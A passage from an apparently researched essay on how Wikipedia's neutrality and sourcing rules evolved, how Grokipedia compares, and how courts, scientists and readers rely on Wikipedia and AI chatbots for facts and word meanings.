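The evidence is weakest on what people expect of one another. Hu and colleagues grouped searches into subjects such as health, news and shopping. In 24 of the 30 largest groups, people began at a Google product more than half the time. "Google" has also become an ordinary verb for searching the web. But people may start there only out of habit, not because others expect them to.

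"Look it up" sounds like a norm when one person says it to another in an argument. It even implies that the doubter must find the proof. But it doesn't specify what would settle the question, whether the top result, a health agency's page or a set of studies. Two people can both look up whether wine is good for the heart, find different pages and have no agreed way to choose between them. None of these experiments asked whether people feel obliged to search before they disagree, or whether they expect criticism for rejecting what a search turned up. The answers would show whether search created a norm for settling disputes or only a common starting point.

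## Wikipedia: rules on neutrality and sources

People who look up a disputed fact often land on Wikipedia, where volunteer editors have been arguing since 2001 about what settles a question. Unlike search engine users, these editors wrote rules for settling one. The rules have lasted, but editors now apply them so differently that some articles state a firm conclusion on subjects they once presented as uncertain.

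### The three content rules

Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, quotes the three rules that editors have to follow:

- **Neutral point of view:** Articles represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias."
- **Verifiability:** Other people can check that the information comes from a reliable source.
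- **No original research:** Editors cite published sources that directly support what they write, so they can't add findings or theories of their own.

Neutrality is the oldest of the three. Larry Sanger, who started Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, brought the idea from Nupedia, a slower-moving encyclopedia that had a neutrality policy in 2000. In *Nine Theses*, Sanger recalls that the early editors hoped to agree on a text that set out the competing views side by side and attributed each to its best representatives, though they did not expect to agree on the facts.

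Sanger also takes credit for the ban on original research and for parts of the verifiability rule, though both became separate written policies only in 2003, after he had left. Anyone can edit under a pseudonym, so readers can't judge an article by its author's credentials and need another way to check it. The ban on original research helped editors turn away people with their own theories of physics. An editor may be unable to refute such a theory but can easily check whether a reputable journal has published it.

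### How editors settle a dispute

Suppose an editor rewrites an article to say that a daily glass of wine protects the heart, and another editor undoes the change. The earlier text stays up while they argue on the article's talk page. If they can't find a compromise, they can post on a noticeboard to ask for the wider community's views. A change needs "consensus", which according to Steinsson usually means that two thirds of participants support it and show that they know the site's rules. Without consensus, the earlier text stays.

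When editors keep undoing each other's work, the dispute may go to one of Wikipedia's roughly one thousand administrators or to its Arbitration Committee, which has 13 to 18 members. The community elects both. They mostly punish bad behavior and leave article content to other editors.

This procedure protects an article's existing content, since slightly more than a third of participants can block a change. Steinsson chose to study Wikipedia partly because large changes seemed unlikely there.

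### From "controversial" to "pseudoscience"

Steinsson followed the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, in areas from health and climate to religion and history. For each year from 2001 to 2020, he took a stable version of each article and placed it on a five-step scale. Skepchick's *Study*, a blog post about his paper, gives the homeopathy article's wording at four of the steps:

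| Step | How the opening treats the fringe view | Homeopathy article |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Fringe normalization** | Presents it without criticism | – |
| **2. Teach the controversy** | Presents an active dispute between two sides | From 2001: a "controversial system of alternative medicine" |
| **3. False balance** | Stresses the evidence against it but leaves room for rebuttal | From 2006: a "lack of convincing scientific evidence" |
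| **4. Identification of the fringe view** | Makes clear that the scientific community rejects it | From 2013: "considered a pseudoscience" |
| **5. Proactive fringe-busting** | States as fact that it is wrong | From 2015: "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" |

None of the 63 articles became more favorable to fringe views. Older articles tended to start at the lower steps and move up, while newer ones tended to start higher.

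This change made the homeopathy article better calibrated. The early wording was a hedge about as unhelpful as "experts disagree", and the evidence supports the later verdict. But Steinsson picked subjects with a fringe side, so his sample can't show how editors handled questions that are still open. When a question is still open, as with moderate drinking, an article at step 5 would be worse than one at step 2.

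### How departures changed the rule

To explain the shift, Steinsson used process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events from records and checking each step for the evidence it should have left. Nearly every edit and comment on Wikipedia is public, so he could read the arguments on talk pages and noticeboards, the arbitration rulings and the histories of individual editors. He sorted editors into two camps. The "pro-fringe" camp wanted a wide range of sources and wanted every claim attributed to someone, while the "anti-fringe" camp wanted strong sources and plain statements of fact. His explanation has four steps:

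1. **The rule was ambiguous.** Representing views "fairly" and "proportionately" could mean letting each side speak, as most early editors thought. It could also mean stating the scientific view as fact when hardly any good source disputes it.
2. **One camp won the early disputes.** Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 largely supported some of the anti-fringe camp's views, and the sanctions fell mainly on prolific editors from the other camp. Experienced editors, many of them anti-fringe, also wrote new guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008).
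3. **The losers left.** Some kept editing against consensus until administrators banned them. Others quit or cut back, often complaining of bias and of a cabal. A third group adapted to the new reading of the rule and so helped to establish it.
4. **The remaining editors reinterpreted the rule.** They met less resistance each time, and newcomers learned their reading as the correct one.

Departures matter so much because of the two-thirds threshold. Suppose 60 editors want to ban a newspaper as a source and 40 object. The proposal fails with 60% support. If 15 of the objectors then leave Wikipedia, the same 60 supporters make up 71% and the ban passes, although nobody has changed their mind. Steinsson thinks roughly this happened with the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid that editors voted in 2017 to stop using for statements of fact. Earlier attempts to ban sources had failed, but many of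 the editors who blocked them had left by 2017. Over the next four years, the community banned 38 more sources.

Each decision about a source also made later disputes easier to win. If the *New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees, editors who consider both papers reliable have to report two views. Once they rate the *Post* unreliable, as they have, only one view is left in reliable sources, and they can state it as fact without any change to the neutrality rule or the newspapers' coverage.

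Steinsson also checked whether the departures extended beyond these 63 articles. He sampled hotly contested votes on how the neutrality rule applies to fringe topics, then looked up whether the voters on each side were still active, had left or cut back, or had been banned. Pro-fringe voters disappeared at a higher rate. He argues that the raw numbers understate the loss because many of them had been unusually prolific. One who cut back sharply had made about 65,000 edits.

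The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, notes that Steinsson published his ratings of the articles but not his classification of the editors. This makes it harder for other researchers to check why the articles changed than to check that they did. The review also objects that he counted conservatism as part of the pro-fringe camp and liberalism as part of the anti-fringe camp, with little justification. If many conservatives with no interest in pseudoscience left, that could look like a loss of pro-fringe editors.

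The Signpost contrasts his result with older research by Greenstein and Zhu, who concluded in 2012 that Wikipedia's coverage of US politics was moving from left to right, mainly because of new articles. They later found that most articles changed only mildly from their initial slant. Both findings could be right, since political slant differs from support for pseudoscience. But changes as large as those in the homeopathy article may be unusual.

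### Other explanations for the shift

Steinsson's timeline counts strongly against the idea that Donald Trump's election, the Brexit referendum and the spread of fake news sites in 2016 made editors stricter. The homeopathy article had reached its final step by 2015, and editors had been arguing about unreliable sources for nearly a decade before 2016.

Editors might also have changed their minds gradually. Steinsson accepts that some did, but found that many in both camps voted the same way for years. This finding is crucial to his theory, because departures matter less if the editors who stayed were changing their minds anyway. The finding also depends on the data about editors that he did not release.

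A third possibility is that the sources changed and the articles followed. He replies that scientific and news coverage did not move in the same direction on all 63 subjects. This is a fair answer for the whole sample but a weaker one for individual articles. For example, the evidence on climate change grew stronger over those two decades, so an article on it would probably have become firmer under either reading of the rule.

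Finally, a new generation of editors could have brought new standards. Steinsson doubts this because newcomers usually lose disputes with veterans, and because many of the earliest editors described themselves as scientists or holders of advanced degrees. His theory holds up reasonably well against all four challenges, though better evidence and some changes of mind probably contributed alongside the departures.

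### The same rules in Croatian

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) explains that neutrality is one of five founding principles shared by every language edition of Wikipedia. Beyond these principles, each edition's editors write, interpret and enforce their own policies. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators filled Croatian Wikipedia with far-right bias and disinformation from at least 2011 until 2020, and reverted, blocked or banned editors who objected.

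Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp." The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave known deniers' much lower figures for the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates. An editor could have defended this equal weighting as showing both sides.

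The departure of dissenters strengthened the winners on Croatian Wikipedia, as it had on the English edition, but the Croatian winners were spreading falsehoods. Steinsson uses this contrast to argue that the English edition's path was not inevitable. Serbian Wikipedia, similar in age and facing similar threats, largely escaped capture. Based on interviews with members of the Croatian and Serbian communities, Kharazian and colleagues propose that three features made the Croatian edition vulnerable: it was a valuable target, its bureaucracy was not very open in the early years, and its members preferred personal, informal organization to formal procedures. Two editions are too few to show which of these features mattered most.

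By 2020, volunteers had ended the capture by removing many of the administrators and banning the worst offenders. The damage lasted about a decade but was reversible.

### What lasted and what changed

On these subjects, Wikipedia's editors abandoned the original default of presenting both sides, even though the site's procedures protected existing text. They kept the neutrality rule, and the camp that won early disputes kept its advantage. The founders' intentions had much less influence. Sanger wrote the rule to produce articles that describe a controversy, and he has condemned how editors have interpreted it. Wales was more relaxed, saying in 2006 that "a community fills it with meaning over time."

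Similarly, the instruction in OpenAI's model spec to assume an objective point of view might stay in place for years while the company's staff and raters change their idea of what is objective. Anyone who tracked only the document would miss the change. Early decisions about hard cases, such as which sources count as reliable on alcohol, could then matter more than the general principle.

Departures could have a similar effect on AI assistants. If people who dislike an assistant's flat verdicts move to a rival, and the developer trains on feedback from those who remain, verdicts will seem more popular than they were among all users. This is speculative, and one important difference is that a developer doesn't need the support of two thirds of its users to change a default, so no minority, satisfied or dissatisfied, can block the change.

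### "Citation needed" and lists of sources

Wikipedia's editors mark an unsupported claim with the tag "citation needed", and people now use the phrase as a retort in arguments unrelated to the site. The tag was already familiar enough by 2007 for the webcomic *xkcd* to base a joke on a protester holding it up during a politician's speech. The phrase is more specific than "look it up" because it puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim and makes clear that a citation would meet it.

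This is the clearest sign so far of a website's working rule becoming something people demand of one another. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and a familiar joke shows only that people know the rule. To be a norm, the rule would also have to feel binding to people when nobody on Wikipedia is watching. The demand may also be shallow, since Google's users rarely click the sources cited in its AI summaries.

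Wikipedia's judgments about particular sources have spread as well. Its Perennial Sources list covers outlets whose reliability editors have often debated, with labels such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) count 880 web domains on the list, note that the American press has covered it extensively, and use it to compare encyclopedias. Judges and technology companies also rely on Wikipedia's articles, and so indirectly on its editors' choice of sources. Other groups, such as NewsGuard, rate sources independently, so Wikipedia isn't solely responsible for the practice.

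A list like this is an unusually open form of source deference. Readers can see each source's rating and the discussion behind it, whereas someone using an assistant usually can't find out why it relied on one page rather than another.

### Sanger's objections

Sanger wrote *Nine Theses* about 25 years after Wales's company hired him to start an encyclopedia. He argues that "consensus" has become a fiction that insiders use to silence dissent, and that Wikipedia now favors a globalist, academic, secular and progressive outlook. He wants to abolish the source list, which he considers a set of blacklists. He also wants to bar articles from taking sides on divisive topics, even where one side dominates academia or the mainstream media, and to allow competing articles on the same subject, each written within a declared framework.

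His complaint about the process fits Steinsson's history quite well, since both describe one side gaining control as its opponents left or were banned. They disagree about whether the result is better. Some quantitative evidence also supports the charge of bias. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Bayer, 2024) reviews a report in which a conservative think tank found a "mild to moderate" left-leaning bias in the sentiment that Wikipedia attaches to political terms. Sentiment is an imperfect measure, because an accurate article about a politician with a bad record will also sound negative.

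Sanger overstates how strictly editors apply the source list. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 21.8% of the Wikipedia articles in their comparison cited at least one "generally unreliable" source, while 0.6% cited a blacklisted one.

His neutrality proposal would be most useful on questions that the evidence leaves open. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on whether vaccines cause autism, the proposal would bring back the false balance of the early years. Competing articles would let readers see the best case for each outlook, but they would do little to settle disputes, because each side could cite the article it preferred.

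### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, on October 27, 2025. Within days, Triedman and Mantzarlis copied nearly all of its roughly 885,000 articles and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, these articles averaged 0.90 and the rest averaged 0.77. Two independent articles on the same subject would also score fairly high, so the second figure does not mean that Grok copied 77% of the text. But some articles without the notice repeated Wikipedia's text word for word, and one reproduced a typo.

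Sourcing changed much more than wording:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| **Citations to "generally reliable" sources** | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| **Citations to "generally unreliable" sources** | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| **Articles citing a blacklisted source** | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia articles were nine times as likely as Wikipedia articles to include a blacklisted source. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources overall, but that alone would only roughly double the chance. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, while the corresponding Wikipedia articles never cited it.

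Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list is somewhat circular, so Triedman and Mantzarlis also used reliability scores that combine the ratings of outside experts. Wikipedia still did better, with 27.4% of its citations going to higher-quality domains, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. However, academic sites made up 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two of Wikipedia's.

An AI-written encyclopedia thus inherited much of Wikipedia's text without its standards for sources. On some subjects it also returned to Wikipedia's early default. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta calls the AI-written encyclopedia the "teach the controversy" encyclopedia because its entry on vaccines and autism prominently featured discredited researchers with retracted papers.

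On Grokipedia, by contrast, readers can suggest a change, but Grok decides whether to accept it. In the first months, a decision typically took about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision after late April, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. As a test, they submitted the news that SpaceX had gone public in June, and it joined the queue. They also found that the public log now listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, even where the article still seemed to include them.

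When Wikipedia editors reach no decision, the earlier text also stays in place, but the two sides can keep arguing in public and bring in other editors. Grokipedia's contributors had nobody to appeal to. Grokipedia was taking edits again by October 1, according to *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A month later, in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still found many errors but thought Wikipedia could learn from how well the AI found obscure details.

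So far Grokipedia has not come close to replacing Wikipedia as a source for other AI systems. In a March 2026 analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson, the search marketing company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from systems such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, or 70 times as many, though Grokipedia was then only about five months old.

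## Courts, science and platforms that rely on a common reference

Judges, scientists and social media companies also rely on Wikipedia, even where rules or professional customs discourage it. Their experience suggests how institutions might come to depend on AI assistants, which are at least as convenient and already consulted by some judges.

### Irish judges and Wikipedia

Irish judges justify their rulings by citing earlier cases, and lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's decisions. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Wikipedia affects which of those decisions judges cite. Faculty and students at Maynooth University's law school wrote summaries of 154 Supreme Court cases, at a time when Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. The researchers paired the cases by area of law, year and past citations,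 then published one randomly chosen summary from each pair on Wikipedia and held back the other. Of the 77 published articles, 66 went up in May 2020, and they counted citations until the end of that year.

| Court | Extra citations per month for a case with an article | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **All three courts** | 0.122 | 0.074 |
| **High Court** | 0.129 | below 0.001 |
| **Court of Appeal** | −0.003 | 0.885 |
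| **Supreme Court** | −0.005 | 0.931 |

The cases had averaged 0.52 citations a month in the year before, so the overall increase was 23%, though the evidence for it is marginal. All of it came from the High Court, where the average had been 0.193 and an article raised citations by 66%. Most articles had been online for only seven months, so they produced only about 80 extra citations in total. The 66% is relative to the cases without articles, whose High Court citations fell as the pandemic reduced the number of judgments, while citations of the cases with articles held roughly steady.

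Thompson and colleagues suggest that workload explains why only the High Court responded. It hears witnesses and establishes the facts, which the two higher courts mostly take as given. It also had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. This explanation is plausible, but the courts differ in other ways. Supreme Court judges, for instance, may know their own court's decisions better.

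The articles also seem to have influenced how judges wrote. Judgments that cited a case with a published article moved closer to the article's vocabulary than judgments in the comparison group, even when the researchers left out the articles' direct quotations. This evidence is weaker than the citation evidence, with significance levels between 3.5% and 13.7% depending on the method.

Judges may not have read the articles, since lawyers could have used them in their filings, which the researchers couldn't obtain. Thompson and colleagues suspect that judges or their staff did read them, because the cases with published articles gained citations as support for a ruling but hardly any as cases that the judge set aside as different. If lawyers on both sides had been using the articles, both kinds of citation should have increased. But supporting citations were already about seven times as common,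 so even an equal percentage increase would have added about seven times as many of them.

None of this shows that a judge decided a case wrongly. The more likely harm is that a relevant precedent goes unnoticed because nobody has written an article about it. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the trial, urges the legal profession to make sure easily accessible legal analysis is comprehensive and expert, since judges already rely on it.

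American judges have been more open about using Wikipedia, especially for questions of fact. Their opinions first cited it in 2004. By 2010, at least 117 state and 326 federal cases had cited it, and in October 2022 a database search found 545 state and 1,834 federal cases, according to Thompson and colleagues. These counts may include opinions that mention Wikipedia only to reject it, and they leave out judges who read an article without saying so.

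### Scientists, doctors and platforms

Universities discourage citing Wikipedia. MIT's guidelines, for example, tell people not to use it as a source in an academic paper, and only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite it directly. But Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, found that it influences scientific writing anyway. (In a footnote to an early draft, Thompson, who works at MIT, mentions that Wikipedia reminded him how many kinds of t-test there are.)

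For that draft, Thompson and Hanley had PhD students write 43 chemistry articles on graduate-level topics that Wikipedia lacked. They published about half on Wikipedia in January 2015, then compared the vocabulary of new journal papers with that of the published and unpublished articles. On average, publishing an article changed about one in every 830 meaningful words in a paper. The effect was larger in papers on closely related subjects. A second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, attracted too few readers for a useful test.

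The changes appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but not clearly in descriptions of methods. Chemists may therefore have used Wikipedia to explain their work rather than to plan it. But the study covered only papers published within about nine months of the articles, and many of those chemists would have planned their experiments before the articles existed. The later version leaves out the one-in-830 figure and reports that the new articles changed hundreds of related papers, and that papers gained citations when Wikipedia listed them as references.

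Doctors use Wikipedia too. In a 2009 study that Thompson and Hanley cite, 70% of junior physicians checked it for medical information in a given week, and they did so for 26% of their cases.

Social media companies have openly relied on Wikipedia. In March 2018, YouTube announced that it would show Wikipedia text with videos on subjects that attract conspiracy theories. YouTube had not consulted Wikipedia, whose unpaid volunteers would do some of its fact-checking. Facebook began testing Wikipedia descriptions of news publishers in 2017 and added panels based on Wikipedia to its search results in 2020.

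These labels let a company avoid giving its own verdict on a disputed fact. They also repeat Wikipedia's mistakes, including vandalism that editors have not yet removed. But a viewer who disagrees with a label can see its source and dispute it with Wikipedia's editors. AI-written Community Notes, which appear under posts on X, raise a similar problem but don't have the same body of editors.

### Judges who ask chatbots what words mean

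American judges often read a contract or statute according to its *ordinary meaning*, which is how people generally use the words. That is partly a question of fact, and judges have begun to ask chatbots about it.

In *Snell v. United Specialty* (2024), a landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him after a customer sued over an in-ground trampoline. The policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. Photographs of the trampoline gave Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, the impression that installing it wasn't landscaping, but he found no single test in dictionaries. He wondered aloud, half-jokingly, what ChatGPT would say, and a clerk asked it for the word's ordinary meaning. It gave a broad definition that included paths and fences and covered both practical and aesthetic purposes. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that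 it could be.

Newsom described all this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints the concurrence, but its title overstates ChatGPT's role. The court ruled against the landscaper because his insurance application had said he did no work on playground equipment, so it never had to define "landscaping".

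Newsom argued mainly that models should reflect how ordinary people talk because they learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing. He added that they are cheap and take account of context, and that using them can be more transparent than using dictionaries, whose editors' choices readers rarely see. He wanted judges to treat models as one tool among several, and described his own view as "a pretty firm 'maybe.'" Publishing the questions made his research unusually open, but nobody could fully repeat it because Google had already replaced Bard, the other chatbot he consulted.

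In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" meant. The answers varied little and consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. That definition is hard to reconcile with the court's ruling, which he joined, that a robber had physically restrained a cashier by pointing a gun at him.

*Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) explains that a model's consistent answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A setting called temperature controls how often a model gives an answer other than its most probable one. At the lowest temperature, a model that gives one reading a probability of 51% and another 49% will choose the first every time, so someone who repeats the question won't see that the model is almost evenly split.

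Scher reports a study in which the law professor Jonathan Choi put the same questions about ordinary meaning to eight models. They scored 0.051 on a measure of agreement, close to the level expected by chance. The 1,007 people in a survey scored 0.285, which is higher but still modest, so the ordinary meaning of a disputed word may be unclear even to the public. In another test, Choi reworded one legal question more than 2,000 times, and GPT-4o was sometimes completely confident in one answer and sometimes in its opposite.

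Scher then compared GPT-4 Turbo with eight decisions of another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, on whether a legal text was ambiguous. He asked about each text in 100 different wordings and examined the model's internal probabilities. The model disagreed with the court in four of the eight cases. In one of the other four, both treated a tax statute as clear but read it in opposite ways. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. Still, its sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for a judge, because each side in a lawsuit would word the question differently.

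*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models "are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers." The legal profession has not settled the matter. In August 2026, *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an article in Colorado Lawyer, examined whether courts can use models to interpret insurance policies.

### How judges and officials use AI

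Most of what judges do with AI never appears in an opinion. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so at least weekly. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used, at 38.4%, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, two said they used AI to make decisions and five said they used it to inform decisions.

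The survey's list of 14 specific tasks did not include looking up facts, so the survey can't show how common that is. Judges mentioned it only when describing other uses in their own words. One wrote "fact research", another looked up "non-legal info", and a third sometimes searched Google and read Gemini's answer "when it pops up." A fourth asked general factual questions to find authoritative sources, but did not rely on the AI's answers.

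Judges don't always know how much their chambers depend on AI. Fifteen judges who said they did not use it in their work had earlier reported using at least one AI tool. Some didn't know whether their clerks used it. One judge who used no AI tools had a spouse who used them and passed on the findings.

With no general rule, each judge decides what to allow:

- 33.3% permit AI in their chambers, including 7.4% who encourage it.
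- 17.6% discourage it without forbidding it.
- 20.4% forbid it.
- 24.1% have no official policy.

Judges with strong views for or against AI may have been more likely to reply, so these shares are only approximate. A report by the National Center for State Courts is even less representative. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the center sought out early adopters, and every judge who took part was using generative AI. The judges found it most helpful for administrative work such as planning events and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarize long filings.

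Workload may push judges toward AI, as it seems to have pushed the Irish High Court toward Wikipedia. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that supporters of AI opposed bans even after AI errors in judges' own chambers, because AI could help with backlogs caused by too few judges and support staff. A ban would therefore be hardest to enforce in the courts with the least time to check AI's answers. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, one judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then asked an AI tool for its own version. Checking showed that ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

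Courts have been stricter with lawyers. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT had invented police testimony. It also reports that state and federal judges have disciplined a growing number of lawyers for filing AI-generated documents without checking them. These judges let lawyers use AI but hold them responsible for what it produces.

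Similar errors can get into local law. A city manager in Georgia reportedly used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance that referred to a nonexistent zoning district (Cawley (2026), in *'Reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law'*). An ordinance is public, so residents can check it against the city's zoning code. They would have a much harder time catching an error if an official asked a chatbot whether data centers strain the water supply and repeated the answer at a meeting.

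### Open citation and silent reliance

If a judgment cites Wikipedia, the losing side can look up the article and argue on appeal that it is wrong. Wikipedia also keeps old versions, so the parties can find the one the judge read. A chatbot's answer usually leaves no public record unless the judge publishes it. Newsom did, so his readers could object that asking directly about the trampoline made a yes more likely.

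Even if a judge openly cites a language model, the parties may have no chance to respond if the citation first appears in the judgment. Scher contends that relying on a language model may count as improper *ex parte* communication, which normally means contact with a judge about a case without all the parties present. Judges could reduce this problem by showing both sides the prompt, the model's name and its output, and inviting replies before ruling.

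Witnesses face questions much earlier than judges' clerks, who are not cross-examined. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report and then had to defend it in court.

Silent reliance can be hard to detect even when every citation is sound. The Irish judgments cited genuine Supreme Court decisions. A lawyer could dispute whether a decision was relevant, but could not see that a Wikipedia article had made that decision easier to find than others. A judge who uses an assistant only to find authoritative sources has the same problem, because checking every source it offers won't reveal what it left out.

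Rules against citing a source may make this worse. If MIT keeps Wikipedia out of a paper's references, the writer can still read Wikipedia but has a reason not to mention it. A court that bans chatbots without checking for compliance may likewise end up with clerks who use them without saying so.

The long use of Wikipedia also shows that an institution can depend on a source without accepting it as proof. Judges and scientists read Wikipedia for years while their professions told them not to rely on it. Institutions could come to depend on assistants in the same way. If courts still demanded original documents, an assistant's answer wouldn't settle a dispute.

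### What would be hard to undo

Platform labels would probably be the easiest of these uses to reverse. YouTube could remove its Wikipedia panels or take their text from another encyclopedia, and viewers wouldn't have to learn a new way of checking facts.

Judges can quickly ban AI from their chambers, but keeping it out would be harder. A clerk who never opens a chatbot may still see an AI answer above Google's search results, and legal publishers have added AI to research services that courts already use. If courts come to rely on AI to keep up with their caseloads, they may lack the staff to work without it. Government purchasing rules could then matter more than an individual judge's policy.

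The source of wording in scientific papers is hard to trace. Thompson and Hanley could detect Wikipedia's average influence on scientific papers but could not tell which ones it had affected, so nobody could correct them. But a few borrowed words in an introduction matter little if the experiment is sound.

Case law is a more serious concern because judges build on earlier judgments. Once a High Court judgment cites a case, later judges and lawyers can find the case there, even if Wikipedia deletes the article that first drew attention to it. An early advantage could therefore grow, as in the urn that Paul David described. The Irish trial ended too soon to test this. The higher courts showed no sign of the effect, so appeals provide some protection, but only in cases that are appealed.

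An AI-generated definition would be hardest to remove if a court adopted it in a majority opinion. Newsom's concurrence isn't binding, but if the majority had defined "landscaping" as ChatGPT did, lower courts might have had to apply that definition in later cases under the same law, and insurers would have written new policies around it. Even if a better model later gave a different answer, it would usually take a higher court, or the same court reconsidering its precedent, to change the definition.

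## Experiments on readers: verdicts, hedges and citations

Most people who consult an assistant leave no record of what they made of the answer, so researchers have run experiments on how readers respond to verdicts, hedges and citations. The style of an answer changes how much people trust it, often without helping them tell whether it is right. There is far less evidence that people carry these reactions over to other sources, which would have to happen for an assistant's default to become a norm.

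### Verdicts on headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw fact checks written by people, a third saw ChatGPT's fact checks, and a fourth could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact checks. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed.

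Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Among people who had to see ChatGPT's, it was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is surprising at first, because ChatGPT recognized 90% of the false headlines. But it did badly on the true ones:

| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 true headlines** | 3 | 13 | 4 |
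| **20 false headlines** | 0 | 2 | 18 |

A checker that called every headline false would have caught all the false ones and been useless. The human fact checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT seldom had a clear answer. (Participants also knew which checks came from ChatGPT, so distrust of AI may account for some of the gap.)

ChatGPT's fact checks made readers' beliefs less accurate when the verdicts were wrong or uncertain. Belief in true headlines that it labeled false fell by 13 points, and belief in false headlines that received an uncertain verdict rose by 9 points. The uncertain verdicts often began with "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as mild support. ChatGPT gave uncertain verdicts on only two false headlines, so the 9-point rise could easily depend on their wording.

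AI answers did more good in a later experiment. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, had 1,265 people rate political statements on a five-point scale, read some responses and then rate the statements again. The control group read responses from three other participants. The treatment group read two of these and one from a bot, which tailored its argument to the reader's likely news sources and preferred style. Ratings moved toward the truth by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. (A table in the paper has these two figures the wrong way round, but the text and the other results support this reading.)

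The two experiments differ mainly in the information the AI was given. Proma and colleagues told their bot whether each statement was true and gave it a database of more than 70,000 news articles, while ChatGPT had to work out the answer itself. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, likewise removed the six of 55 news items that their AI had misjudged, and people's accuracy rose by 21% while they were using it. So people tend to follow an AI that is right, but these experiments can't show how often an ordinary assistant would be right.

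An assistant's reasons may matter as much as its verdict. Rani and colleagues describe work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting evidence against the theory. A flat "No, that's a myth" may therefore do little to change the mind of someone who already believes the myth.

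### What a hedge does to readers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. In two of the groups, the researchers randomly chose half of the answers to begin with a hedge, whether or not the answer was right.

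| | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| **No hedges** | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| **"I'm not sure, but..."** | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| **"It's not clear, but..."** | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and get more answers right. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy, and neither effect was statistically significant.

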